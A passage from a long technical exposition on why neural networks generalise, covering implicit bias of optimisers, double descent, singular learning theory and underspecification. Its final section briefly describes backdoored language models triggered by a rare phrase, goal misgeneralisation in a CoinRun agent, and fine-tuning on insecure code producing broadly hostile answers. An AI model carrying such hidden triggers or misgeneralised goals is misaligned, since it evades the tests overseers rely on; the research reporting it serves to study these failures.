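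The two arrangements also compute different functions. For an input 70° from one training input and 170° from the other, the two-unit solution outputs 0.34 and the one-unit solution outputs 0. The theorem therefore narrows the possible results of training, but not always to one. Lyu and Li also constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction of the weights circles forever.

In the paper's experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin kept growing long after the networks had fitted the data. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, it reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the training set. With a learning rate that rose as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, by which time the loss was below 10^(−800). The margin also grew in networks with offsets, which the theorem doesn't cover.

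### Small starting weights and low rank

The size of the starting weights can change which function a network converges to, even when the initial function is the same. Woodworth and colleagues (2020) studied networks that compute a linear function whose weights are w_i = u_i² − v_i², where u_i and v_i are the trained parameters. If every u_i and v_i starts at α, the initial function is zero for any α. Gradient flow reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm when α is very large, and the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to zero, when α is very small.

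In the two-weight example, these limits are (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). With small α, each weight initially grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The input (1, 2) makes w2 grow exponentially at twice the rate of w1, so w2 fits the label almost alone. Training from α = 0.001 ends at approximately (0.0016, 2.4992).

Matrix factorisation, which fills in the missing entries of a table using a product of matrices, also tends towards simple solutions, where simple means low rank instead of few non-zero weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs in certain perpendicular directions. Researchers first conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights would minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

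Razin and Cohen (2020) gave an example that no norm can explain. Three entries of a two-by-two table are known:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unknown | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Putting 0 in the empty cell gives a table with a small norm, but gradient flow can instead make that entry grow without limit. Suppose the initial product has a positive determinant, meaning that the product of its diagonal entries exceeds the product of the other two. Under the conditions of the theorem, gradient flow keeps the determinant positive. As the loss falls, the two off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so the determinant can stay positive only if the unknown entry keeps growing. When the bottom-right entry is 0.01, for example, the unknown entry must be about 100 or more.

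Every norm of the table therefore grows to infinity, although a solution with a small norm exists, and the table approaches rank one. Razin and Cohen conjectured that training tends towards low rank rather than a small norm. Li and colleagues later gave theoretical and experimental evidence that training from infinitesimally small weights works like a greedy procedure that starts with a low-rank solution and raises the rank only as needed. Simon and colleagues describe similar behaviour in deep linear networks, which learn the components of a task with the largest singular values first.

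Non-linear networks trained with squared loss are hard to describe this way, even when they are very small. The 2022 review reports that no non-trivial function of the weights is always minimised by training a single ReLU unit from zero. The unit's final weights have at most twice the norm of the smallest weights that fit the data, so the smallest norm is still a rough guide to where training ends.

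### Very wide networks and low frequencies

The least-squares theorem applies almost unchanged to the linearised networks mentioned earlier, which are very wide and have the usual scaling of starting weights. Their output stays close to a linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·(θ − θ0)

The linear model uses the gradient ∇f(x; θ0) as a fixed list of features in place of the input x. Training with squared loss therefore reaches the weights closest to the starting weights θ0 among all those that fit the training data.

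This determines the final function without simulating the training. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. If the initial outputs are zero, the final function is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

where y is the list of training labels, K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. This method is kernel regression. For the linear model with training input (1, 2) and label 5, K is 5 and the kernel value for the new input (1, 0) is 1. The prediction is 1 × (1/5) × 5 = 1, as before.

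The kernel also shows which functions the network learns quickly. Some patterns of error across the training inputs are eigenvectors of K, which means that multiplying by K only rescales them, by a factor called the eigenvalue λ. During gradient flow, each such error shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). For a shallow ReLU network with offsets and inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are waves, and λ falls roughly as 1/k² for a wave with k cycles. A wave with ten cycles then takes about 100 times as long to learn as a wave with one. Researchers call this preference for low frequencies spectral bias. (Frequency here describes how rapidly the output changes as the input changes, not how fine the detail in a picture is.)

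The preference remains after the network has fitted all the data. If eight training inputs are spaced evenly around the circle and each is labelled with the cosine of its angle, a one-cycle cosine wave and a seven-cycle one both fit every label. The kernel's squared norm multiplies the square of each wave's amplitude by 1/λ, so it is 49 times as large for the seven-cycle wave as for the one-cycle wave. The interpolating function with the smallest norm is a mixture of all the waves that fit, but the one-cycle wave makes up about 95% of it.

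Whether the kernel approximation holds depends on how the network is scaled as well as how wide it is. Simon and colleagues explain that multiplying the final layer by a further factor that shrinks with width makes the weights move more, so the network learns new features and the approximation fails even at infinite width. They found a similar change at ordinary sizes when they trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved as the loss fell, but when they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and turned towards those of the smaller network.

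### Sign descent, Adam and Muon

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most among steps of the same Euclidean length. Measuring length differently gives a different optimiser, which often converges to a different solution. The table shows where each optimiser converges in the two-weight example when started from zero with very small steps.

| Optimiser | Rule for each step | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
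|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Move along the gradient | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | Change only the weight with the steepest gradient | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| Sign descent | Change every weight by the same amount | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

Adam reaches the same weights as sign descent here. It divides each weight's recent average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size. The gradient for w2 is always twice that for w1, so the division cancels the difference and both weights change equally. (This ignores ε, a small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.)

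In this example, each method reaches the solution that is smallest by its own measure, which is total squared weight, total absolute weight, or largest weight. With more examples and squared loss, a method can miss that solution. Gunasekar and colleagues found a case in which the limit depended on the step size, and even infinitely small steps did not reach the expected solution. For separable data and logistic loss, however, they proved that steepest descent maximises the margin relative to its own norm.

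*Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends this to homogeneous networks and any norm. If the direction of the weights converges under steepest descent with infinitesimally small steps, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the same norm. Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient flow is the case of the Euclidean norm, and sign descent is another case.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that a linear model trained with Adam on separable data converges to the largest margin relative to the largest weight. Their analysis leaves out ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. In practice, once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam's steps resemble those of gradient descent. Whether Adam behaves as the proof describes or more like gradient descent therefore depends on when training stops.

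Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, makes the singular values of each update approximately equal. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved that Muon maximises the margin of multiclass linear classifiers relative to the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The theorem in *Flavors of Margin* suggests a similar result for homogeneous networks trained by an idealised Muon without momentum, though only for KKT points.

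None of these limits is best for every problem, as the no-free-lunch results imply. In the example, only coordinate descent finds the correct weights if they are (0, 2.5), while sign descent finds them if they are both 1.67.

### Double descent

Classical theory suggests that test error falls and then rises as a model gets larger. Belkin and colleagues (2019) drew attention to a second fall that can occur once the model is large enough to fit all the training data, and named the whole pattern double descent.

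The smallest-norm solution explains the fall in test error in linear models. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, very few weight settings fit the data, and fitting the noise in the labels usually takes very large weights. Adding features usually makes the smallest norm that fits the data much smaller, and cannot increase it, because the previous solution still fits if the new weights are zero.

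The table gives the average effect for 100 examples with normally distributed features of equal variance and label noise of variance 1. The middle column is the squared error on new examples that comes from fitting this noise. With d features and n examples, it is d/(n − d − 1) before the model can interpolate and n/(d − n − 1) afterwards. The right-hand column is the average share of the correct weights' squared length that the solution misses, which is 1 − n/d when d exceeds n.

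| Features | Error from fitting noise | Share of the signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0% |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0% |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

With 10,000 features, the noise adds almost nothing to the test error, but the model also misses nearly all of the signal. Adding equally strong features is therefore not enough for good predictions. Whether the second fall takes test error below its earlier minimum depends on how the signal is distributed among the features.

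### When fitting noise is harmless

Benign overfitting needs a few strong features that carry the signal and very many weak ones that can absorb the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, one feature of variance 1 whose correct weight is 1, and a million irrelevant features whose variances add up to 10. The labels again have noise of variance 1.

The weak features of any two examples form patterns that are almost at right angles, so the smallest-norm solution can store each example's noise in that example's own pattern with little effect on the others. A new input matches none of these patterns closely, so the stored noise adds about 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001 to its squared error. The solution gives the useful feature a weight of about 1,000/(1,000 + 10) = 0.99. The model fits every noisy label exactly, yet its total squared error on new examples is only about 0.2% above the unavoidable noise.

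Changing the weak features can ruin this. If there are only 2,000 of them with the same total variance, the stored noise adds about 1 to the squared error, doubling it. If there are still a million but their total variance is 10,000, the weight on the useful feature falls to about 0.09, because the solution also uses the weak features to fit the signal. Bartlett and colleagues (2020) proved general conditions for avoiding both problems in linear regression: the strong directions must be few compared with the number of examples, the weak directions must be many, and the total variance must be small compared with the number of examples times the largest variance in any direction.

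Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, note that most such results apply to linear or kernel models, and propose an explanation for networks that learn features. They define a reservoir of directions in the training outputs along which training has not reduced the loss, and prove that errors in these directions do not affect test predictions. They attribute benign overfitting to label noise that lies in this reservoir. But under their formulas for squared loss, the reservoir is empty once the network has fitted every label exactly. Their theorem can explain why noise is harmless when training has not fitted it, but benign overfitting concerns noise that the network has fitted.

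### Smallest weights and shortest programs

A small norm is not obviously the same thing as simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects the two for one kind of network. Suppose every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ. Among all networks of that kind that compute a function f, the smallest sum of squared weights satisfies

(smallest sum of squared weights)/δ² ≈ K(f)/log₂ K(f)

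where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows to infinity.

Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a small norm means few non-zero weights. Recording the position of each one takes about log n bits, where n is the number of non-zero weights, so the network has a short description. Conversely, the pattern of zero and non-zero weights can store a program at nearly the same number of bits per non-zero weight, and the rest of the network can read and run that program.

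The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They add a position to their working memory on each pass, so they can carry out any computation. Their weights have limited precision and magnitude, but the calculations are exact and the network can be as large as necessary. Musat expects the result to hold for most looped architectures that can run any program. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers.

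The approximation is also poor at moderate sizes. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ, but the construction in the proof uses about 375,000 just to store the program. For two functions with short programs, such as "always 0" and "the first digit", the theorem does not determine which has the smaller norm.

Musat shows that minimising the training loss plus a suitable penalty on the weights would compress the data almost as well as the best combination of a program and a list of its errors. This holds only at the global minimum, and only if the penalty has the right strength for the task. The theorem does not show that training reaches this minimum, and Lyu and Li's result guarantees only KKT points, even for the networks it covers. No training procedure could always find the minimum, because a program that found the smallest network for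 every string could estimate Kolmogorov complexity closely enough to produce the contradiction that proves it uncomputable.

The result also does not extend easily to random weights. If the weights of larger and larger looped networks are drawn independently from one distribution, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost all the networks never produce any output. Random weights therefore do not necessarily produce a function often just because its minimum norm is small.

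Musat's generalisation bound applies to any of these networks with a small norm, however training found it and even if it is not the minimum. A network with a small norm has a short description, so the description-length bound limits its generalisation gap.

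## Singular learning theory and the volume of good weights

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much of the weight space around the point where training ends performs almost as well as that point, whereas norms and distances describe the point itself. It is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings instead of adjusting one setting to reduce the loss. Researchers disagree about how much it explains about networks trained by gradient descent.

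### Why networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different weights always give different functions and the loss curves upward in every direction from the best weights. Neural networks meet neither condition, which makes them singular models. In the two-weight network b × ReLU(ax) from the discussion of sharpness, every positive pair with ab = 1 computes the same function, so the best weights form a curve and the loss is flat along it. In a larger network, if all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any values without changing the function.

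For a regular model with d weights and n examples, a standard approximation to the classical complexity penalty is (d/2) ln n, or half of ln n per weight. The approximation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum, so it penalises a singular model even for directions in weight space that don't change the function.

### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If the loss is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point, then as ε shrinks to zero

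V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the allowed excess loss halves.

For two weights, each between −1 and 1, the loss w1² + w2² is regular. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2. The loss (w1w2)² is zero along both axes. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a cross of area 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

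| Allowed excess loss ε | Area for w1² + w2² | Area for (w1w2)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

A smaller λ means that good weights occupy more volume. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and can be much smaller.

Unlike sharpness, λ does not depend on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 at every setting with ab = 1. Rescaling makes the valley narrower, which changes only the constant c.

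### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior density φ(w) over weights. After n examples it gives each w a probability density proportional to φ(w)e^(−nL_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average training loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−nL_n(w)) over the prior. It plays the same part as ln(1/P(S)) in the bound for random weights, and is small when the model, before training, gave the observed labels a high probability. Watanabe proved that

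F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded

where w* is an optimal setting of the weights. The λ ln n term comes from the volume formula. Weights with an excess loss far above 1/n have almost no influence on the average, while those below 1/n count nearly in full. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n. In a regular model this is the classical (d/2) ln n.

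The learning coefficient λ also determines the Bayesian learner's expected generalisation error, which is λ/n to leading order for n examples. Error means the KL divergence from the true distribution to the learner's prediction, averaged over the posterior. With 100,000 examples, a regular model with 1,000 weights has an expected error of about 0.005 nats. A singular model with the same number of weights and λ = 50 has a tenth of that. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains that the theorem requires some setting of the weights to match the true distribution exactly, and the loss to satisfy a condition on how much it varies between examples.

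### A simple solution against an accurate one

The formula also applies separately to the neighbourhood of each solution, which makes it possible to compare them. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50, and another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 200. Leaving out the smaller terms, their free energies are

- simpler solution: 0.10n + 50 ln n
- more accurate solution: 0.09n + 200 ln n

The simpler solution has the lower free energy as long as 0.01n is less than 150 ln n, which holds until n reaches about 180,000. With 100,000 examples, its free energy is about 10,576, compared with 11,303 for the more accurate solution, so the posterior odds are about 10^316 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. With 300,000 examples, the odds are even larger, but in favour of the more accurate one.

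The switch is abrupt because, near the critical size, every 1,000 extra examples multiply the odds in favour of the accurate solution by about 10,000. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition. The bounded terms can change when it happens. If the prior made the region around the accurate solution e^100 times less probable, the switch would come about 11,000 examples later.

If the two solutions had the same loss, the one with the smaller λ would have more posterior mass at every large sample size, and the ratio of the two masses would grow as n^150.

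### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

For a few small models, mathematicians can work out λ by hand with a technique from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. For trained networks, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict the volume to a neighbourhood of the trained weights w* and estimate the exponent by sampling:

1. Record the training loss at w*.
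2. Start a random walk at w*. Each step follows the gradient of nβL_n, adds random noise, and includes a pull back towards w*. The number β is usually 1/ln n.
3. Average the training loss over the walk, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

This works because the volume of weights with an excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ − 1), and the walk visits each of them with a probability density proportional to e^(−nβε). Together, these give an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), which does not depend on the constant c. With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,700, so an average rise in loss of 0.02 gives an estimate for λ of about 174.

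The result depends on how far the walk can move. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the neighbourhood can lower λ but never raise it, because a region's coefficient is the smallest coefficient of any point inside it. The definition also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a network may not have reached partway through training.

### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data early, performs poorly on new data for a long time, and then improves quickly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies it in two-layer networks that learn to add whole numbers modulo a prime p. The hidden units square their inputs, which makes the mathematics tractable. For a typical solution with K hidden units, the paper derives λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

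Estimates from trained networks rose linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. This is a weak test, because the network has d = 3pK weights, so d/2 also rises linearly with both. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896, while d/2 is 81,408. Wider networks had proportionally higher estimates, but all of them eventually generalised, so the estimate does not indicate which width generalises.

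Over training runs from 100 random starts, the estimate of λ, calculated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new data climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The total curvature of the loss followed much the same course at first, but began to rise again once accuracy had levelled off, while the estimate of λ kept falling.

Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a memorising region with high λ to a generalising region with lower λ. Their formulas do not establish that generalising solutions have lower λ. With the same p and K, the formula for memorising solutions gives at most 27,136, compared with 80,896 for generalising ones. The comparison is unfair, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed, and a generalising solution that uses fewer distinct hidden units would have a lower value. The evidence for their interpretation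 is therefore the measured fall in the estimate.

### Learning in stages

While the training loss is still falling, the free-energy formula suggests the opposite movement, from simple, inaccurate solutions to accurate ones with higher λ. Earlier experiments found that λ increased in this way in small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs, and in transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

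*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The proof covers tasks in which no possible sequence of events can exceed the optimal reward, such as deterministic tasks where the network can represent an optimal policy.

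A network was trained to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. Training went through three stages, and the table gives the average estimate of λ over 25 runs.

| Behaviour | Estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
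| Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each drop in regret came with a rapid rise in the estimate. During the last stage the estimate fell slowly while the behaviour stayed the same, which resembles the late fall in the grokking experiment.

The theory predicts this order, but so would any account in which networks learn crude behaviour before detailed behaviour. Elliott and colleagues also chose the reward settings that most often produced both transitions. When the reward for reaching the cheese faded more slowly with time, some agents skipped the corner-seeking stage.

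No theory yet explains even the stages in which deep linear networks learn. Each plateau in their training lies near a saddle point, where moving the weights in some directions lowers the loss. The usual definition of λ fails there, because the volume of weights with loss at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine lists finding the right substitute as an open problem.

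### Changing the coefficient on purpose

Wang and Murfet used the theory to choose an intervention. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested. The other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it accepts the string ")(", which the first rejects.

Wang and Murfet estimated how giving each training example more weight would change λ for each solution, then altered the data to raise λ for the rule they did not want. Retraining on the altered data shifted the proportion of networks that learned each rule. This is stronger evidence that λ affects which rule a network learns than a correlation during training would be. But the most influential examples were almost nested or almost balanced strings, and giving these more weight could affect gradient descent for reasons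 unrelated to λ. They also describe the assumption that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours as a hypothesis.

### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Levine states the main objection: "Watanabe's theorem is Bayesian; gradient descent is not." A posterior assigns probability across the whole weight space, while gradient descent follows a single path from its starting point. For example, in the linear model with training input (1, 2) and label 5, every solution on the line w1 + 2w2 = 5 has λ = 1/2. The learning coefficient therefore gives no reason to expect one solution over another, but gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting weights.

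A second mismatch is that n in the formula counts independent examples, while repeated passes through the same data add training steps but no new examples. Elliott and colleagues match n to the number of episodes seen so far, which is reasonable when each episode is new. Grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so Cullen and colleagues do not equate sample size with training time.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, August 2026) narrows the gap. It studies gradient descent with a small learning rate and random noise of equal strength in every direction, starting from weights with zero loss. The paper examines where the noise moves the weights along the set of zero-loss solutions.

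Suppose training starts at (1, 0) with the loss (w1w2)². The valley around the w1-axis has a width proportional to 1/w1, so it is ten times as wide at w1 = 0.1 as at the starting point. Random movement has more room towards the crossing at (0, 0) than away from it, so the weights drift inward on average, with strength 1/w1. Larsson's calculation suggests that they reach the crossing and stay there. The crossing has the same λ as the rest of the axes but a higher multiplicity. With the loss (w1²w2)², weights that start on the line w2 = 0, where λ is 1/2, drift to the line w1 = 0, where λ is 1/4, and do not return.

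For general real-analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion that also tends towards smaller λ. A method that moves only locally can therefore, in principle, favour smaller λ, as Bayesian inference does, but only within a connected set of solutions. The movement takes a number of steps proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate. Larsson has not proved that the process converges to the candidate limit, and requiring an analytic loss excludes ReLU networks.

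The noise is the most serious difference from ordinary training. If a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise in SGD vanishes and the weights stop moving, whereas Larsson's noise continues. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that noise which depends on the current weights describes SGD in deep linear networks more accurately than equal noise in all directions. It also reports that the noise for each component dies away once the network has learned that component, unless the labels are noisy, and that the noise mainly affects the timing of the stages, not their order.

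Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, consider two separate sets of solutions with a barrier of height h between them, again with equal noise in all directions. If ε is now the strength of the noise, the average time to cross is proportional to

e^(h/ε) × ε^(λ − d/2) × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

where λ and m belong to the starting region. At ε = 0.01, lowering λ by one makes the stay about 100 times as long, other things being equal. This is a counterpart in time to the larger posterior probability of such regions. But with a barrier of height 1, the first factor is about 10^43, so no realistic training run would cross at all. The result helps to explain why a network would remain in a region of low λ, but not how it would get there from another one.

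### Exact singularities and finite samples

Another objection concerns the large-sample limit. The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorem but argues that the approximation's error can be enormous at realistic sample sizes in models with very many weights. The singularity also has to be exact.

Adding 0.000001 × (w1² + w2²) to the loss (w1w2)² makes the model regular, which raises its formal λ from 1/2 to 1. At an excess loss ε of 10^(−8), the added term roughly halves the volume of good weights, but that volume still shrinks at a rate closer to ε^(1/2) than to ε. It shrinks in proportion to ε, as λ = 1 implies, only when ε is below about 10^(−12), which matters with a trillion examples or more. With 100 million examples, 1/2 is still the better description. An estimate made by sampling at a realistic scale would also be closer to 1/2, so it may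 be useful even where the formal λ is not, though the theorem then gives it less support.

### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who worked on the comparison of SGD with the prior over functions, raises a more basic objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, because it takes the parameter–function map as given and this map is what needs explaining.

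Skalse's example is a learner for polynomials whose weights make a complicated polynomial count as simpler than a plain one. A smaller construction shows the same thing. Let A and B be two functions that agree on the whole training distribution but differ elsewhere, and let a learner with ten weights compute

f(x) = B(x) + w1 × (A(x) − B(x) + w2h2(x) + … + w10h10(x))

where h2 to h10 are fixed functions, none of which is a combination of the others on the training inputs. If w1 is zero, the learner computes B whatever the other nine weights are, so λ = 1/2. To compute A, it needs w1 = 1 and all nine other weights at zero. The training loss does not restrict w1 there, so λ = 9/2. The posterior odds in favour of B therefore grow roughly as n^4, even if A is "always 0" and B is as contorted as anyone likes.

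In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, separates two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He accepts that the theory does not answer the second question, and that some popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse agrees with the division but finds the first question less mysterious, since a Bayesian can give some probability to every computable model from the start.

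Murfet argues that the theory makes progress on the second question by reducing it largely to why networks have low learning coefficients on natural data. Skalse agrees that this reduction is not trivial, but expects more progress from studying the parameter–function map directly. Both sides expect low learning coefficients to go with ordinary simplicity in real networks. Another participant called the polynomial example pathological, and Skalse agreed.

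Skalse is right about what the theorems establish, since the construction with ten weights satisfies their conditions. The explanation from random weights is limited in the same way, because the probability P(f) also depends on the parameter–function map. Measuring P(f) does not explain why an architecture has that map or why natural data suits it. The learning coefficient adds a way to compare solutions near the weights that training reached, which random sampling cannot do for a large network.

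Even a complete answer to Murfet's second question would cover only the training distribution, where functions A and B do not differ.

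## Functions that agree in training and differ elsewhere

A generalisation bound does not rule out functions that are wrong only on inputs that are rare or absent in training. Ruling them out requires a further assumption about either which inputs will occur or which function training returns.

### Changes on rare inputs

Take a function f and change its answers on a set of inputs whose total probability under the training distribution is p. Call the altered function g. On all other inputs the two functions give the same answers and make the same mistakes, so their true risks satisfy

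|R(f) − R(g)| ≤ p

Each training example falls outside the altered set with probability 1 − p, so n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1/10,000 and there are 10,000 examples, that probability is about 37%. When every example misses the set, f and g fit the sample equally well. A sample needs about 3/p examples, here 30,000, to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered input.

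Any upper limit on average error that exceeds f's true risk by p or more is also compatible with g, and getting a limit below that level takes a lot of data. A model that makes no mistakes on 10,000 fresh test examples has a true risk of at most about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which is still three times the probability of the altered inputs. A description-length bound gives a slightly higher limit for g, because g's description has to include the change. But for an interpolating function of 8,000 bits and 60,000 examples, an extra 100 bits raise the limit only from 8.8% to 8.9%.

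This argument shows only that g is possible. Whether training is likely to return it depends on the inductive bias. The possibility matters most when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. For example, a person who tampers with a language model can make it misbehave only on prompts containing one unusual phrase, and tests on ordinary prompts will almost never reveal the change.

### Bounds for a different distribution

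Let Q be the distribution of examples that a model receives in use, and R_Q(f) the error rate of f under Q. Suppose the correct labels stay the same and no input is more than k times as probable under Q as under the training distribution D. Then R_Q(f) is at most k times R(f), the error rate under D, so with k = 10 an error rate of 1% can rise to at most 10%. If Q produces inputs that D never produces, no such k exists.

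Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound in 2010 that does not need k. For problems with two labels, every function f in a class H satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R(f) + Δ + J

- Δ: for each pair of functions in H, take the difference between how often they disagree under D and how often they disagree under Q. Δ is the largest such difference.
- J: the smallest total of the two error rates, under D and under Q, that any single function in H achieves.

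Let h be the function that achieves J. Under Q, f's error rate is at most h's error rate plus the probability that f and h disagree. The surrogate bound of Bazinet and colleagues uses the same step. Moving from Q to D changes this probability by at most Δ. Under D, f and h can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R(f) + R(h). Adding these terms gives the bound.

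Calculating J requires labelled examples from Q, and with enough of those we can measure R_Q(f) directly. Calculating Δ requires only unlabelled inputs, but for a large network Δ is usually close to 1. In the seven-bit problem, suppose D produces only inputs that begin with 0 and Q only inputs that begin with 1. The network can express two functions that agree on every input from D and disagree on every input from Q, so Δ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The same happens with two collections of photographs that have no images in common, if the network can express nearly every function on them. A smaller class of functions can reduce Δ, but it may contain no function that is accurate under both distributions, which would make J large.

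### Repeated training runs

Models with similar held-out accuracy can differ widely on other kinds of input. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in their random seed, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

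In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many functions that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The team found underspecification in image classifiers, medical models and language models. Changing the random seed hardly affected ordinary test scores but affected scores on stress tests much more. These tests used inputs such as pixelated photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

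Networks trained from different random seeds also disagree on ordinary test inputs. Yiding Jiang, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Christina Baek and Zico Kolter reported in 2022 that two runs disagree on about as many test inputs as each gets wrong. With two labels and 10% error, the runs therefore share only half of their mistakes. They attribute this pattern to calibration, which means that the share of runs giving an answer matches how often that answer is right. Suppose that 80% of runs label each photograph in a group "cat", the rest say "dog", and 80% of the photographs do show cats. A random run is wrong on 32% of them (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and two random runs disagree on 32%. Calibration often deteriorates when the distribution changes, which makes disagreement a less reliable guide to error.

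In reinforcement learning, the functions that fit the training data can amount to different goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin in 2022 tests, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward throughout training. The researchers called such failures goal misgeneralisation, and found them much less common when the coin was placed randomly in even a few per cent of training levels. More variety does not always remove the wrong rule at once. Elliott and colleagues' agents went through their corner-seeking stage even though the cheese was elsewhere in most episodes. Counting and simplicity arguments about the goals of more capable models start from cases like these.

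Researchers have since found the same pattern in transformers and language models. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from many random seeds on tasks such as counting and addition with the digits reversed. On inputs longer than those in training, the runs could fall into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed, so an average over such runs describes neither cluster.

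The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of selected questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning did not have this effect when the requests said that the flawed code was for a security class. A model that only writes flawed code and a model that is also hostile in general both fit the fine-tuning data, so accuracy on new coding requests would not distinguish them.

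Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later studied similar models trained on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes to its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution, which changed behaviour on other subjects too, achieved a lower loss than the narrow one for the same size of weight change. This resembles the preference for small norms proved for simpler models, although no theorem covers fine-tuning at this scale.

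### Shortcut features

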